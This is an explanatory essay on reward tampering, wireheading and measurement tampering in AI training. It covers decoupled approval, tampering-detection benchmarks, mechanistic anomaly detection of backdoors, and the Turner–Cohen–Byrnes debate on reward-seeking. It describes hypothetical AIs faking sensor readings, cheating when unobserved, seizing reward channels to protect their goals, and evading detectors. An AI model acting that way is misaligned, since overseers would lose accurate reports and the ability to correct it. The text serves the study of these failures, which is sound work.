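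More generally, if at most *q* states give false information, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and his co-authors think that stories and laboratory evaluations could meet these conditions under reasonably realistic assumptions. Watching a person is less reliable, because the agent sees only what the person does in the current situation and may systematically misread it.

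The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a supervisor who thinks wax strawberries are real, because that supervisor will give the same wrong answer in the greenhouse and the laboratory.

Without richer data, the agent can choose at random among states with high observed reward, as a quantilizer does. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt and good states are common, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step, far below 0.99.

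Control engineers have a related way of checking a channel. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) considers an attacker who alters some of the bits a sensor sends. The sender inserts known bits at fixed positions, and the receiver compares them with what arrives to estimate how often the attacker alters a bit. Greenhouse designers could do the same with benches whose contents they know. But the estimate depends on the attacker treating the known bits like any others, and an AI that could recognise test benches might report accurately only on those benches.

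### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled approval, proposed by Uesato's team, applies Everitt's idea to single actions. As in *MONA*, a supervisor scores each action for its overall effect, and the agent tries to maximise only the next score. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken, so an action that corrupts the score is reinforced by the corrupted score. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the scored action.

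Suppose the supervisor gives gardening 0.9 and the picture trick 0, but carrying out the trick adds 1 to the next score. In ordinary approval training, gardening earns 0.9 and the trick earns 1, so the agent learns to use the trick. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and asks the supervisor about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. Whichever action it asks about, the trick adds 1 to the score half the time. Gardening then averages 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the trick averages 0.5, so the corruption raises both scores equally and the gap stays at 0.9.

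Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. Let *k* be the action the agent asks about in state *s*, δ(*s*, *k*) the supervisor's score, *c* the corruption, and π(*k* | *s*) the probability of choosing *k*. The average training update is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)]

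The corruption separates from the rest because it depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*. The last factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1. On average, training proceeds as if the corruption did not exist.

They tested the method in REALab on a task in which the agent should collect small apples, unlock a door and take a large apple. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They used policy gradients and also Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

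| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL on true rewards that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

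The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary RL came from approval itself. The approval agents are myopic, and they tampered only when their route to the apples took them past a block. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

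The supervisor in these tests was unusually good, because its scores came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. The proof assumes that the corruption affects all questions equally. An AI that persuades its supervisor that pictures are as good as fruit raises the score only for questions about pictures, and decoupling does not cancel that increase. Uesato's team call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that the method might still work if the agent rarely takes them, but they did not prove it.

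### Looking for tampering without labelled examples

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can judge an action. If an AI does things people do not understand, there may be nobody who can tell which of its good-looking results are real. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test what a detector can do in that situation.

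Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted examples, which are simple, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted examples, the measurements may all be positive either because the outcome happened or because something interfered with them. A detector may train on the texts and measurements from both groups, and it is told which group each example belongs to. It isn't given the true answers for the untrusted group, so it has no labelled examples of tampering. Roger's team left these out because the labels would have to come from some further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and they wanted methods that would work even if that measurement failed too.

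The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements, which corresponds to the predictor in the vault example. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. Roger's team compared each method with simple baselines and with a detector trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling.

| Dataset | What the text describes | Measurements | Result |
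|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which some code protects a diamond object and other code tries to steal it | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan for reaching a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
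| Text properties | Instructions to edit a passage if it meets certain conditions | Whether the edited passage has three features | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | A program, its purpose and some tests | Whether the program passes each test | No method beat the simplest baselines |

In one diamond example, the thief removes the diamond, a hard rock remains in the vault, and earlier code has changed the functions that report shine and contents. All three readings are then positive. (The paper is inconsistent about how close the four successful methods came to the ceiling on this dataset.)

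The method that did best on the stories looks for signs of failed tampering. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, then applies the probe to cases in which all the measurements are positive. If a plan that fakes all three measurements resembles plans that fake only one or two, the probe will detect the resemblance. In the last two datasets, measurements often disagree without any tampering. For instance, a wrong program may pass some tests and fail others. The language model also predicted the measurements less accurately in those datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.97 for individual measurements in the diamond set but 0.77 for program tests.

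Roger's team wrote or generated the tampering in these datasets beforehand instead of training an AI to do it, so the datasets include no attempts to evade detection. The REALab agent that got past its detector suggests that tampering by a trained AI could be much harder to detect.

### Asking what produced the reading

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which needs no labelled fakes. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the diamond in the vault. The proposal is to find why the cameras normally show a diamond, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case.

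ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists who know nothing about the rules have only two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about once in a million steps, but the scientists see this about once in 10,000.

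The scientists train a model to predict the sensors, and the model happens to work by simulating the grid. They can then explain the extra coincidences by events inside the model, where sometimes five cells form a glider, nothing gets in its way, and it crosses A and then B. When the sensors next fire 100 steps apart, the scientists check whether those events occurred in the model's simulation. If they did, a glider caused the readings. If two separate gliders crossed the sensors, or some device imitated a glider's effect on them, the explanation does not apply and the scientists flag the case.

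The training data will also contain a few odd causes. The scientists therefore require an explanation to account for only, say, 99.9 per cent of the pattern, and they flag a new case if any such explanation leaves it out. An explanation can omit an odd cause that produces only 0.01 per cent of the pattern and still meet the threshold, so they will flag that cause whenever it appears.

ARC applies the same test to strawberries. Their shape, colour, seeds and flavour normally occur together because strawberry plants produce fruit that has them all. A laboratory imitation has the same appearance and flavour for another reason, so it fails. An exact copy made atom by atom also fails, and ARC has come to regard that as the right answer. A strawberry that a robot picks should pass. However, fakes that match real strawberries in every observation must be very rare in the training data, or they become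 part of the normal explanation.

The hardest cases are real but unusual, such as gliders made by a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them. A detector that rejects these gliders has learned to find anything strange, which is less useful than finding fakes. ARC hopes to use the two sensors to identify the latest event that causes both to fire, the glider's passage, and to ignore how the glider arose, but it is not sure this will work. The detector might also flag everything, because every new case has some rare feature and it is very easy to add "unless that feature is present" to an explanation. ARC's more recent research overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

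Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a simpler version on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned from the models' internal activity behind easy, correct answers, and were then tested on detecting the faulty rule on hard questions. One method, which also learned from unlabelled test cases, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. Scores generally fell when the researchers used more names than the two in the original version of the test. Some detectors had probably been recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning, which is another case of learning "no pictures" instead of "a real strawberry".

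The strongest recent results come from Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many slightly altered copies of a network and record how the error on each input varies between copies. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their errors should rise and fall together, so an input is suspect if its error does not vary with that of any trusted example. They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained in to change the model's behaviour, and the method scored between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, and the best older method scored 0.76. In another, the model had learned to make its internal activity look normal, which lowered the best older method's score to 0.91 but did not affect the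 new method's score.

This is a large advance on the detectors of 2023, but on a different task. A backdoor is an extra mechanism added to a network. An AI planning to use a fake strawberry might rely on the same knowledge of fruit, light and cameras that it uses for real ones, so the two cases could be harder to tell apart. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also need examples for which they trust the network's reasoning as well as its answer. For the strawberry, someone would have to know that the AI was thinking about the fruit, which people usually infer from its answers.

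### Adding more sensors

It may seem simpler to add sensors until faking is too difficult. A photograph fools a webcam but not a scale, and a wax strawberry of the right weight does not smell right. Suppose the AI can fool any one sensor with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and can grow a real strawberry, which satisfies every sensor, with probability 0.9. Faking is more likely to succeed than growing if there is one sensor, and still slightly more likely if there are two (0.9025). With three sensors, the probability of faking all of them falls to 0.857, so an AI whose only goal is the right readings will grow a real strawberry.

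The number of sensors needed rises steeply as the AI improves. If it can fool each sensor with probability 0.999, the designers need 106 of them. Adding sensors doesn't help if a single action can replace all the readings, such as writing to the memory cell where the results are stored. Everitt's majority vote has the same weakness, since a vote among three sources fails if the AI can corrupt two of them.

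Extra sensors can also help by making failed tampering attempts visible, as Roger and colleagues point out. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, their footage will differ. In the example with three sensors, about one attempt in seven would succeed on some sensors but not all. If the plant dies, all three report nothing, so disagreement is good evidence of interference, and designers can train against it. But disagreement doesn't show who interfered, because an AI that defends the sensors against a saboteur may leave traces much like those of an AI that tampers with them.

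Some checks make a particular fake harder without adding a sensor. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who replay old camera footage. The system adds small random changes to a machine's control commands, and a learned model predicts how the camera's view should respond. Old footage shows the response to earlier changes, so it does not match the prediction. An AI that issues the commands would know the changes and could fake the response. The designers could instead use something the AI does not control, such as a lamp that flickers at random. This would expose a replayed video but not a plastic strawberry, which would reflect the flickering light just as a real one does.

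Extra sensors make the fake harder to produce, but they do much less to change which goal the AI learns. In ordinary training, their readings match both the webcam's and the state of the world, so they provide no data that would separate a goal about the world from a goal about inputs. They make one proximal goal longer to describe, since "every sensor reports a strawberry" now has to cover a scale and a chemical sensor. But "the memory cell reads 1" is as short as it was with a single webcam.

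## Whether reinforcement learning makes an agent want reward

The odds between the distal and the proximal goal describe a learner that weighs hypotheses about what it should pursue. Most reinforcement learning doesn't work this way. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the behaviour that came before a reward more likely in similar situations. Researchers disagree about whether an agent trained like this would come to want the reward itself.

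### What reward strengthens

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that reinforcement learning generally would not make an agent want reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in your brain, which triggers a process called credit assignment. This process identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and strengthens them. You were probably thinking about your friends, the nearby pizza shop and the slice in your hand, so those thoughts get stronger. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if you were having them. Someone who ate the pizza to activate their reward circuitry would care a little more about reward afterwards, and if this happened often enough, they might become a wireheader.

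Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the greenhouse AI is in the same position. While it tends the plants, its network presumably computes things about soil, leaves and ripeness, and each reward strengthens those computations. Later it learns that a 1 in a certain memory cell triggers the training update, and that it could write the 1 itself. If it did, training would make it more likely to write 1s in future. An AI that already cares about strawberries can foresee that it would then stop growing them, so it has a reason to leave the cell alone. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal other than reward that the AI might have learned by then.

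Turner's claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It concerns "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In the greenhouse, such an AI would choose a report without a strawberry over a strawberry that the classifier misses. Turner also concentrates on model-free policy-gradient training, in which the agent has no separate world model to plan with. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would wirehead, but doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement learning is approaching AIXI.

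An agent with no interest in reward might still seize the reward button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in it that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. If the greenhouse AI took over the memory cell for this reason, observers might conclude that it was wireheading when it was protecting its interest in strawberries.

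### Actions the agent never tries

Some theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms will eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, your learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. The high reward of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back through your estimates of every situation on the way there, until you set off to get it. This doesn't happen, because the theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

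A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the greenhouse AI holds up the picture of a strawberry with probability *p* and gardens otherwise, and training adjusts a single number, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). Policy-gradient training multiplies each reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action changes with this number. That rate is 1 − *p* for the picture and −*p* for gardening. The picture earns 1 and gardening earns 0.9 on average, so the average update is

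*p* × 1 × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × 0.9 × *p* = 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)

The update is always positive, so with unlimited training the AI ends up holding the picture. But when *p* is small, the update is tiny, because the AI learns about the picture only by trying it. If training follows these average updates with a step size of 1, the AI needs roughly 10/*p* updates before it is as likely to choose the picture as to garden.

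| Initial chance of trying the picture | Average updates needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,100 |
| 1 in a million | about 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 10 billion |

Incomplete exploration therefore delays the picture trick without ruling it out, and the delay can easily outlast training. This delay offers much less protection if the AI experiments with pictures early on. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing the button would do to it.

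An agent can also find a trick through imagined experience. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen points out that a modern algorithm can train an agent on experience generated by a learned world model. Ten billion imagined attempts may be feasible even when ten billion real ones are not. However, imagined attempts reinforce the trick only if the model predicts that the picture will bring reward. An AI whose model predicts reward only from real strawberries would practise gardening in its imagination too. With this kind of training, the AI's beliefs about the source of its reward matter, even though the training algorithm itself never compares hypotheses.

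### What selection for reward can produce

Turner argues that training need not produce reward-seekers just because it selects networks that get a lot of reward. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

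The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a similar observation in an essay on its behavioural selection model. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, others predict a mixture of context-dependent habits, and others predict an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three predictions are justified in the same way, by arguing that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours, so this argument gives no reason to expect one over the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motivations just as seriously, because they would also lead an AI to act in ways that training favours, though they carry different risks.

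Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide to how reinforcement learning will shape agents. In the Hear This Idea interview, he calls it a slow and rather dumb optimiser that learns only from what actually happens to organisms. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed for long enough for evolution to adapt people to them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm with a good world model could simulate a world with sperm banks, test its policy there and correct it. Cohen expects future algorithms to discard policies that miss out on reward much faster than evolution does. This weakens the analogy with evolution, but even a faster algorithm can make this correction only if it has some real or simulated case in which seeking reward and doing the task require different behaviour.

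### Turner's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has argued that current methods could at best give an AI a goal about its sense data or its reward, and that a powerful AI with either goal would kill us. In a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Turner argues that nobody knows how to make a network care about its sense data or its reward either. He says that training strengthens computations, and that in a robot that handles rubbish, those computations may well be about rubbish.

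Turner compares reward to the treats a trainer uses to teach a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may first give a treat when the dog lifts its front paws off the ground, but only because this is a step towards standing. If reward works this way, it makes little sense to ask whether a reward function would be safe for an AI to maximise. Turner would rather ask what kind of thinking the reward function will produce in the AI.

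The reply removes the presumption that training produces a proximal goal by default, but it doesn't make the distal goal the default. If nobody can aim training at either one, the AI may end up with something else, such as a liking for ripe red objects. Turner and Yudkowsky agree that a trained system need not pursue the quantity that trained it, and Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for this, but they disagree about what follows. Turner thinks evolution tells us less than the way each person's reward circuitry gives rise to that person's values, a process that has run billions of times and is more like training an AI. On this view, human values are themselves an example of reward shaping a system without becoming its goal, which Turner sees as a reason for hope.

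### Desires in an agent that plans

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do have an explicit world model and planner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides such an agent into two parts. One part makes plans to satisfy its desires, which attach to concepts in its world model. The other part is a simple process that updates those desires. When something happens, this process compares the actual reward with the predicted reward, which is how desirable the event seemed. The difference is called the reward prediction error. If an event that seemed worth 10 points brings a reward of −5, the process lowers the desirability of the concepts that were active at the time.

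The planner in this design judges imagined plans by its present desires, which past rewards have shaped. It cannot use the reward function to score those plans, so it may correctly predict that a plan would bring a huge reward and still find the plan unappealing. Similarly, someone who has never tried cocaine can believe every description of its effects without feeling drawn to it. The descriptions change the person's world model, but only experience of the drug would change their desires much.

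An agent that knows about its own reward signal can come to want it, as it can anything else it has a concept of. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants reward and nothing else. If hedonism is a rough human equivalent, as he suggests, almost everyone has a weak drive but almost nobody has a strong one. He expects much the same of AI, because the updating process will sometimes assign credit to the reward signal but also to many other things.

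A desire for reward that is too weak to affect an AI's behavior on easy tasks could still make it cheat on hard ones. Suppose reward makes up a share *w* of what the greenhouse AI cares about, and strawberries make up the rest. Like the AI that was unsure what its designers wanted, it holds up the picture only if *w* is above 0.9, the chance that a plant succeeds. If the plants were diseased and only 3 in 10 survived, it would hold up the picture whenever *w* was above 0.3.

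Byrnes gives three considerations that affect how much credit the reward signal gets:

- **Timing.** If credit goes mainly to whatever was active just before the reward prediction error, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to get much of it.
- **Order.** The first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit, because there is then no error left to assign. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking, an effect that psychologists have found in animal learning.
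- **Prior bias.** The updating process may prefer to credit simple functions of the senses over abstract concepts, other things being equal. Byrnes suggests this tentatively, from a comparison of two brain regions, and says that he is still confused about how it works.

The first two considerations make wireheading in the narrow sense less likely, but they reduce the likelihood of sensory substitutes much less. The webcam image of a strawberry comes before the reward, and the AI may learn to recognise it long before it has a concept of a fruit that exists when the camera is off. A bias towards simple functions of the senses would favour the image even more. So an AI could have no interest in its reward counter and still have a goal that a photograph of a strawberry would satisfy.

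### How blocking works

The standard model of blocking is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists proposed in 1972 to describe how animals learn from cues. After each trial, every cue that was present changes its value by

Δ*V* = α(*r* − Σ*V*)

Here *r* is the reward, Σ*V* is the total value of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate that is higher for more noticeable cues. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error.

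Suppose the AI first learns to recognise strawberries, and each one brings a reward of 1. The value of the "strawberry" cue rises until it reaches 1. Only then does the AI notice a second cue, "reward signal", which always appears along with the strawberry. The two cues together predict 1 + 0 = 1, and the reward is 1, so

Δ*V* = α(1 − 1) = 0

The value of "reward signal" stays at 0 no matter how many strawberries the AI grows. The AI has learned that the signal accompanies reward, but this has not made it want the signal.

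The result is different if the AI notices both cues from the start. With α at 0.2 for each, both rise to 0.2 after the first strawberry, 0.32 after the second and 0.392 after the third. They level off at 0.5, where their total equals the reward. If "strawberry" is three times as noticeable as "reward signal", they end at 0.75 and 0.25. So a learner that knew about reward before it had any experience of its task would divide credit between the two cues.

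Blocking also depends on the strawberry predicting reward perfectly. Suppose the classifier misses 1 strawberry in 20. Each time it does, the strawberry appears without the signal or the reward, so the value of "strawberry" falls. The next time both cues appear, their values add up to slightly less than the reward, and the signal's value rises by part of the difference. This continues until the signal has a value of 1 and "strawberry" has a value of 0, because the signal is the only cue that always predicts reward. With α at 0.1, "strawberry" loses half its value after about 280 strawberries. Mistakes in the channel therefore favour the proximal goal here, as they do when a learner compares hypotheses.

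Blocking ends more quickly if the AI experiences cheating directly. Suppose an AI that values only strawberries triggers the signal without a strawberry. It predicts a reward of 0 and gets 1, so the error is as large as it was for the first strawberry, and the signal gains value immediately.

The model leaves out planning and the timing of events within a trial, among other things. It also keeps one number per concept, which a large network doesn't do. The calculation supports Byrnes's point that knowing about a reward signal is different from wanting it, but it also shows that this difference protects an agent from wanting reward only if learning happens in the right order and the channel is reliable.

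### Agents that must learn from reward as they go

Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent forms good hypotheses about its environment. Critics who follow Turner object that the agent may never try to work out where its reward comes from. Cohen answers with the example of an agent playing unfamiliar video games. If the agent learns from early rewards what counts as success in each game, and then pursues it, he argues that it is deliberately maximising reward, at least in those games. Because the strategy worked so well there, the agent would at least consider using it elsewhere.

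Cohen thinks an agent that wants reward because it likes winning, rather than for its own sake, would still look for ways to get more. He also thinks the agent doesn't need a concept of the number in the memory cell. In the Hear This Idea interview, he describes an agent that learns to play Mario by watching the score at the bottom of the screen. If it concluded that only the score mattered, it would try to interfere with its view of the score. A chatbot whose user occasionally says "perfect, that's great" might treat those words as the goal and interfere with what the microphone picks up.

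This is a strong argument that a versatile agent must model the source of its rewards. The argument that it would also prefer a faked reward is weaker. An agent can use reward as evidence of what its task is, as a student uses marks to find out what a teacher wants. A student who wants to learn French relies on marks but gains nothing by forging one. Cohen would reply that an agent that forges marks gets more reward, so better algorithms will find that agent. That again depends on whether training ever includes an opportunity to forge them.

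The same games lead to another objection to Turner, from meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A model-free training algorithm can produce a network that runs a different learning algorithm. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and before each pull the levers have a 1 per cent chance of swapping places. A network with no memory learns to pull whichever lever has been better. If the levers swap after training ends, it keeps pulling the same one, even though that is now the bad lever. It has learned an action, and reward no longer affects what it does, much as Turner describes.

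The same algorithm can also train a network that remembers its recent pulls and payouts. The best such network tracks how likely it is that the levers have swapped. After a long run of payouts, its estimate is a little over 1 per cent. Each failure makes a swap four times as likely relative to no swap, so after three failures in a row the estimate passes 50 per cent and the network changes levers, without any change to its parameters. Although the training algorithm only strengthened what came before reward, it produced a network that changes its choices to follow the reward when it moves.

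Meta-learning therefore means that we can't simply infer how a trained agent works from the algorithm that trained it. The mismatch can also run the other way, since a planning algorithm can train a network that has only fixed habits. Meta-learning doesn't prove that the lever-pulling network would wirehead, because the network has never had an opportunity to change its own payout record. But if a third lever wrote payouts directly into that record, and the network happened to pull it, a learned rule of repeating whatever action produces payouts would make the network keep pulling that lever.

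### What Turner has since conceded

In 2022 Turner also argued that an untrained agent has no concept of reward, so its early thoughts will be about other things, and training will strengthen those. If the agent puts rubbish away in a room with blue walls, we don't expect it to end up wanting blue walls, and Turner saw no more reason to expect it to want reward. In a note added in 2025, Turner acknowledged that this argument overlooked language models, which learn about reward from human writing before any reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen their thoughts about reward from the start. In the terms of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the strawberry and reward are both cues from the beginning, so learning about the strawberry doesn't come first and block learning about reward.

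A later essay by Turner gives two other reasons to think reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022. Language models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs seek reward, and may act out the stereotype because they identify themselves as clever AIs. They are also easier to steer than Turner expected, so someone could probably make one prioritise reward by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer without such prompting.

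Turner has said that this prediction would be undermined by a published result in which a system that could either get more reward or complete the task chose the reward in more than 70 per cent of cases, across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations to maximise reward. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the rewards. An AI that finds an easy way to pass a test would not qualify, and neither would a language model that attends to what its grader will accept. An AI could fall well short of this standard and still hold photographs up to webcams, because a photograph fakes the result that earns the reward without tampering with the reward mechanism.

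### Rewards that judge only behaviour

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about where the updating process leads. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he considers what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Nearly all the reward functions in current use are of this kind. He worries that a penalty for lying and stealing looks exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying and stealing. No supervisor catches everything, so the agent's experience will consistently favour breaking rules when it can get away with it.

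Suppose the greenhouse AI gets a reward of −1 each time the gardener catches it using a picture, and 1 each time it uses one undetected. If the gardener catches it nine times in ten, using a picture earns −0.8 on average, and the AI will at first learn to avoid it. But if the AI can tell when the gardener is out, it will come to treat "picture with the gardener present" and "picture with the gardener away" as different actions, worth −1 and 1. With more inspections, it will learn more about the gardener's movements.

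Byrnes uses the example of a prisoner to explain why traps would not fix this. A man tries to escape several times, and the guards catch him and punish him harshly each time. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. We would expect him to leave, because the punishments only taught him which attempts fail and did not remove his wish to escape. Byrnes also doubts that a bias towards simplicity would make an AI prefer "follow the rules" to "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Existing systems can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so learning one more exception shouldn't be difficult.

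He says his conclusion is not certain, since training might not find every strategy that would raise reward. He also leaves open whether such an AI would want reward itself. It might just want to write a good scientific paper and cheat because cheating has helped, though the result would be much the same for someone who wants strawberries.

An agent that understands its training can resist this process. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also by Byrnes, calls one way "deliberate incomplete exploration". Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. An AI that cares about strawberries could likewise refuse to try the picture even once, because one success might change what it wants. Byrnes expects agents with goals about the distant future to protect those goals by default. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would turn down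 a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because they would then stop working on the campaign.

The AI will protect a bad goal as readily as a good one, so designers benefit only if it has the right goal before it becomes able to protect it. Refusing also works better for sudden changes than for gradual ones. Avoiding a first cigarette is easier than noticing when a flattering description of a poor harvest becomes misleading, and Byrnes thinks training could lead an AI from flattery to manipulation by such small steps.

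Designers could instead limit the updates themselves, but Byrnes sees problems with both continuing training and stopping it early. Continued training makes the AI's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. Stopping early leaves the AI to apply half-formed desires to situations its training never covered.

Byrnes thinks human compassion offers a partial solution, because it involves a reward that depends on what a person is thinking. You would refuse to destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens in return for a cup of bubble tea for your spouse, even if nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people mainly when they are physically present and stops updating this ability when they are not, so unpunished harm to someone far away doesn't teach it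 that such harm is fine. To copy this in the greenhouse, designers would need a reward that depended on whether the AI believed it had grown a strawberry. They would have to read that belief from its network, which is the problem that the Alignment Research Center's honest reporter was meant to solve.

### Rats, patients and drugs

Much of this argument relies on the example of people and animals, who have reward systems but don't usually spend their lives stimulating them. Olds and Milner's rats are the obvious exceptions. In experiments of this kind, rats have pressed a lever to send current to their brains for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed.

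The rats first pressed the lever by chance, without having worked out that it would be rewarding, and the current strengthened whatever had led to the press. This is the process Turner describes, and it needs no concept of reward. The rats' behavior also shows how thoroughly one easy source of reward can displace an animal's other interests once the animal has tried it. But it provides little evidence about whether a learner that knew of the lever and had never pressed it would seek it out.

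A few people have had similar electrodes. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath reported on a man known as patient B-19, who could press a button to stimulate his own brain during their notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

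The woman's pleas suggest that her other desires survived, even while the urge to use the electrode overrode them. In Byrnes's terms, her wireheading drive had become very strong without becoming the only thing she cared about. These are isolated cases of people who were already ill, and it isn't certain that their electrodes produced reward in the sense that matters for AI. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that some of these electrodes may have made people want more stimulation without giving them much pleasure. Byrnes similarly warns that feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship with the brain's learning signal.

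Drugs provide evidence from far more people. Many people refuse addictive drugs even though they believe the drugs would feel wonderful, as Turner and Byrnes would predict of someone who judges the plan by their present desires. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, report that most addicts get over their addictions by their mid-thirties, often with minimal help. Anaesthetists and airline pilots are remarkably good at giving up once they have been caught and face frequent random tests, with dismissal if they fail. But Holton and Berridge also describe other addicts who behave in extraordinarily self-destructive ways, and many studies find that their brains function abnormally. So people can acquire a drive for something close to reward itself, and how far it dominates their other desires varies with the person and the alternatives they have.

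Turner thinks people mostly decline to wirehead because reinforcement learning has already given them other values, such as caring about their dogs, and wireheading would turn them into someone who no longer acted on those values. But in the same essay, Turner says that most people who weren't very hungry would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza, without the pizza, over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. Turner takes this to show that people are weakly motivated by how things feel.

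Cohen rejects the comparison because people aren't pure reinforcement learners. Many human drives are innate. Teenagers feel attracted to other people before any romantic experience could have rewarded the attraction, and experiments show that infants do many things nobody taught them. If evolution built some goals into the brain, people have reasons to refuse wireheading that a system trained only on reward would lack.

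Turner and Byrnes allow for innate reward circuits, such as those that make sugar taste good, and say that learning builds a person's values on top of them. Cohen's examples are harder to fit into that account, because the desire seems to come before the reward. But learned values could still play a part in these examples, since nobody is born caring about a particular dog or a disarmament campaign. The human evidence is therefore better support for Turner's conclusion about people than for the same conclusion about machines.

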